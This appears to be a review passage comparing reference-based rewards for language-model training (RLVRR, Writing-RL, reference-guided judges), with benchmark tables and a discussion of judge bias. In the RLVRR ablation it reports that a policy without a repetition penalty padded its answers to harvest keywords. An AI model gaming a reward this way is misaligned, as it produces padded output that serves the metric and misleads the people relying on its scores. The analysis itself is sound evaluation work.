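In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the important parts of a reference from its wording. Their method is reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads each question and lists the key points an answer must cover. For each point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together, the keywords make up about 15 per cent of the reference. GPT-4o-mini also writes three to six short programs that check features of style, such as length, number of paragraphs and use of lists.

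During training, software can calculate the reward without running another model:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)} + \sum_{n} w_n c_n(y)\right]$$

Here $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence of the same keywords in the response. LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. Each $c_n$ is 1 if the response passes style check $n$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_n$ add up to 1. When there are several references, each key point uses the one that matches best.

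Suppose the first key point is the opening of the hall, and the reference mentions "1932" and then "mayor".

| Response | Keywords found, in order | Score for this point |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932, and the mayor gave a speech. | 1932, mayor | 1 |
| The mayor opened it in 1932. | mayor, 1932 | 0.5 |
| It opened in 1923, and the mayor gave a speech. | mayor | 0.5 |
| It names the year and the mayor, then names both again. | 1932, mayor, 1932, mayor | 0.5 |

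If the second response scores 1 on the only other key point, its content score is 0.75. If it also passes style checks worth 0.7, its reward is 0.725. Changing "big" to "large" has no effect unless "big" is a keyword, so the method avoids the main fault of the token-level loss. But a harmless change of order lowers the score as much as the wrong year does. A sentence that denies that the hall opened in 1932 can also get full marks, because the program only checks that the words are present.

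The penalty for repetition is essential. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 31.1 on five tests of general requests. Without the penalty, the content score was just the percentage of keywords present, so the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them, and the average fell to 17.8. Removing the content score entirely gave 18.1. The choice of keywords mattered less, since random words from the reference gave 27.0. Removing the style checks gave 28.3.

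Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, with several rewards on the same 10,000 prompts. The table gives average scores on the same five tests.

| Training | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | – | 11.6 |
| SFT | 10,000 | 36.3 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 38.5 |
| BLEU overlap with the reference | 10,000 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood of the reference (RLPR) | 10,000 | 36.7 |
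| LLM judge with a checklist | 10,000 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 39.8 |

The BLEU reward did worse than copying the references. It lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions from 40.9 to 39.4. This conflicts with *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and others, 2025), which introduced the reward and calls it surprisingly effective. The likelihood reward did about as well as SFT on the same number of examples, which fits its close relation to the SFT loss.

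RLVRR leads SFT with 10,000 training examples by 3.5 points, but it leads SFT with 100,000 by only 1.3 points, and by 0.6 when the 3-billion-parameter model is used. Much of the 1.3-point lead comes from IFEval, a test in which programs check whether answers obey instructions about words and formatting. RLVRR led by 4.3 points on IFEval, and its own style checks are similar programs. Without IFEval, the average lead falls to about 0.6 points.

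The example counts aren't quite comparable either, because RLVRR used three references for each prompt. With one reference, the smaller model scored 30.7, close to the 30.5 for SFT on 100,000 examples. Still, matching SFT with a tenth of the prompts is useful when prompts are scarce.

The difference was clearer on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 78.2 on these after RLVRR and 75.7 after SFT on 100,000 examples, and its knowledge score fell from 74.2 to 70.9 with SFT. Training the model to copy ten times as many references therefore weakened some of its other abilities, while scoring its responses against references did not.

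On prompts outside the training set, RLVRR's answers were also slightly closer in meaning to the references than the SFT model's, with similarity scores of 0.78 and 0.76. On the training prompts, the SFT model scored slightly higher, at 0.85 to RLVRR's 0.84. The differences are small, but they suggest that SFT memorized some wording that didn't help with new prompts. Responses in training were limited to 1,024 tokens, so these results cover answers of moderate length. A list of keywords would also miss a contradiction between two sections of a long report if both contained the expected words.

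### A reference to beat

An LLM judge can also compare a long response with a reference and decide which is better, as in *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025). The policy gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A response can therefore earn full reward by being better than the reference, whereas a similarity score is highest for an exact copy.

It is difficult to choose a reference answer of the right strength. If a policy beats the reference 95 per cent of the time, all the responses in a group of eight will win in about 66 per cent of groups. When they all win, GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the policy beats the reference half the time, all eight responses win or all eight lose in under 1 per cent of groups.

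Lei and colleagues collect several references for each prompt, from the policy itself and from four stronger models, and order them by a judge's scores. Training starts with the weakest reference. Once the policy beats it, the next stronger reference replaces it for that prompt, so easy prompts reach strong references sooner than difficult prompts do. The researchers show the judge the policy's response second, because LLM judges tend to favour the response they read first. This makes winning a little harder for the policy and avoids a second comparison in the opposite order.

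The experiments started from models that had already gone through SFT on writing data. On three writing tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 82 before further training, 82.0 after SFT on references and 84.5 after reinforcement learning against them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 84.0, 84.1 and 87.3. More SFT apparently no longer helped, but training the models to beat the references still did. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from changing the references and how much came from comparing responses against them.

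The judge agreed with human judges 75 per cent of the time. A single wrong verdict in a response's favour is enough to move the prompt on to a stronger reference, so the judge's mistakes affect the difficulty of later comparisons as well as the reward.

### Judges that read a reference

A judge can read the reference and decide which of two responses is better, instead of comparing one response with the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using 11 open models as judges on five sets of human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o wrote the references.

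| Instructions to the judge | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| An earlier prompt, no reference | 72.3 |
| The same prompt with a reference added | 74.0 |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7 |
| Pick the response more similar to the reference | 77.7 |
| Use the reference to check facts and quality | 79.1 |

Adding a reference without explaining how to use it raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. The best prompt describes the reference as correct and effective, and instructs the judge to compare facts, especially numbers, against it. Weak judges gained the most. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 61.2 to 69.6 per cent, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 85.6 to 85.9, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got slightly worse.

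GPT-4o judged responses more accurately when it used its own references to check quality (87.6 per cent) than when it had no references (86.8 per cent), but its accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent when it had to pick the response more similar to the reference. A strong judge can already produce much of what its own reference contains, so matching responses to that reference mostly adds the reference's quirks. Better references can still help such a judge. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.8 per cent with its own references and 88.4 per cent after people had corrected them.

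The best prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This is sensible for a short factual question, but in an essay it could penalize a response for including a relevant cause that the reference omits.

Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training in two stages. They first ran SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers to prompts from a set of 60,000. The resulting model then wrote five responses to each prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The best and worst responses became a preference pair for DPO. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval and win rates on Arena-Hard.

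| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with a reward model, no SFT on references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, own judgments without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
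| SFT, then DPO, own judgments with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with a reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

SFT on the references beat DPO with a reward model in three of the four comparisons. The differences on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error, but those on AlpacaEval are not. SFT benefited from DeepSeek-V3 being much stronger than either student, because it showed them better answers than they usually wrote. The reward model worked far better after SFT, raising Llama's AlpacaEval score to 73.9 instead of 49.2, so the two methods complement each other.

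Most of the second stage's gain came from having the models judge their own responses, which improved their scores by about 14 points without references, averaged over the four columns. Adding references raised the scores by another 4 points, enough to match a specialized reward model of similar size without any new preference labels. The references helped most with programming and mathematics. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less.

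Weaker references gave uneven gains. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, adding them to Llama's judgments raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by 1.8 points and its Arena-Hard score by 16.6. This difference makes it hard to predict how well the method would work on another kind of writing.

### When the reference and the judge are related

LLM judges produced most of these scores, and some of the judges are related to the models that wrote the references. GPT-4o-mini wrote RLVRR's references, keywords and style checks, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers on every test except IFEval. A policy that learns to imitate GPT-4o-mini could score higher because of the bias measured in *Preference Leakage*, where judges favoured models trained on the outputs of related models.

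The comparison between RLVRR and SFT is fairly safe from this bias, because the SFT models were trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's text directly. *Preference Leakage* found a larger bias after this kind of training than after preference training, so any bias should favour SFT. RLVRR's lead over the reward model is more doubtful, since the policy trained with the reward model learned nothing from GPT-4o-mini.

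Jiang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with references and checks from Llama 3 70B, which isn't related to the judge. RLVRR's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, almost eliminating its lead over the reward model, which had scored 28.8. Its lead over SFT on 100,000 examples stayed at 0.6 points. RLVRR's average could have dropped because the references no longer came from a model related to the judge, but worse references could also explain it, since SFT lost about 2 points too. Having an unrelated model judge both versions would help separate these explanations.

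The results of Shi and colleagues are less exposed to this bias. They measured judge accuracy against human labels, so a related judge can't inflate it. In their training experiments, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references and versions of GPT-4 were the final judges. The models that judged with references and those that judged without them had also copied the same DeepSeek-V3 answers in the first stage, so any advantage from its style should apply to both. But if DeepSeek-V3 had learned from GPT-4's text, comparisons with models that never saw DeepSeek-V3's answers could still be biased.

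An LLM judge can also be wrong when it has no connection to the models or the reference answers. GPT-4 gave almost equal ratings to the model trained with PrefBERT and a much wordier one trained with an ordinary reward model, but people clearly preferred the PrefBERT model. The length of RLVRR's responses stabilized during training, which makes the same error less likely, but its comparison with SFT used only scores from programs and LLM judges.
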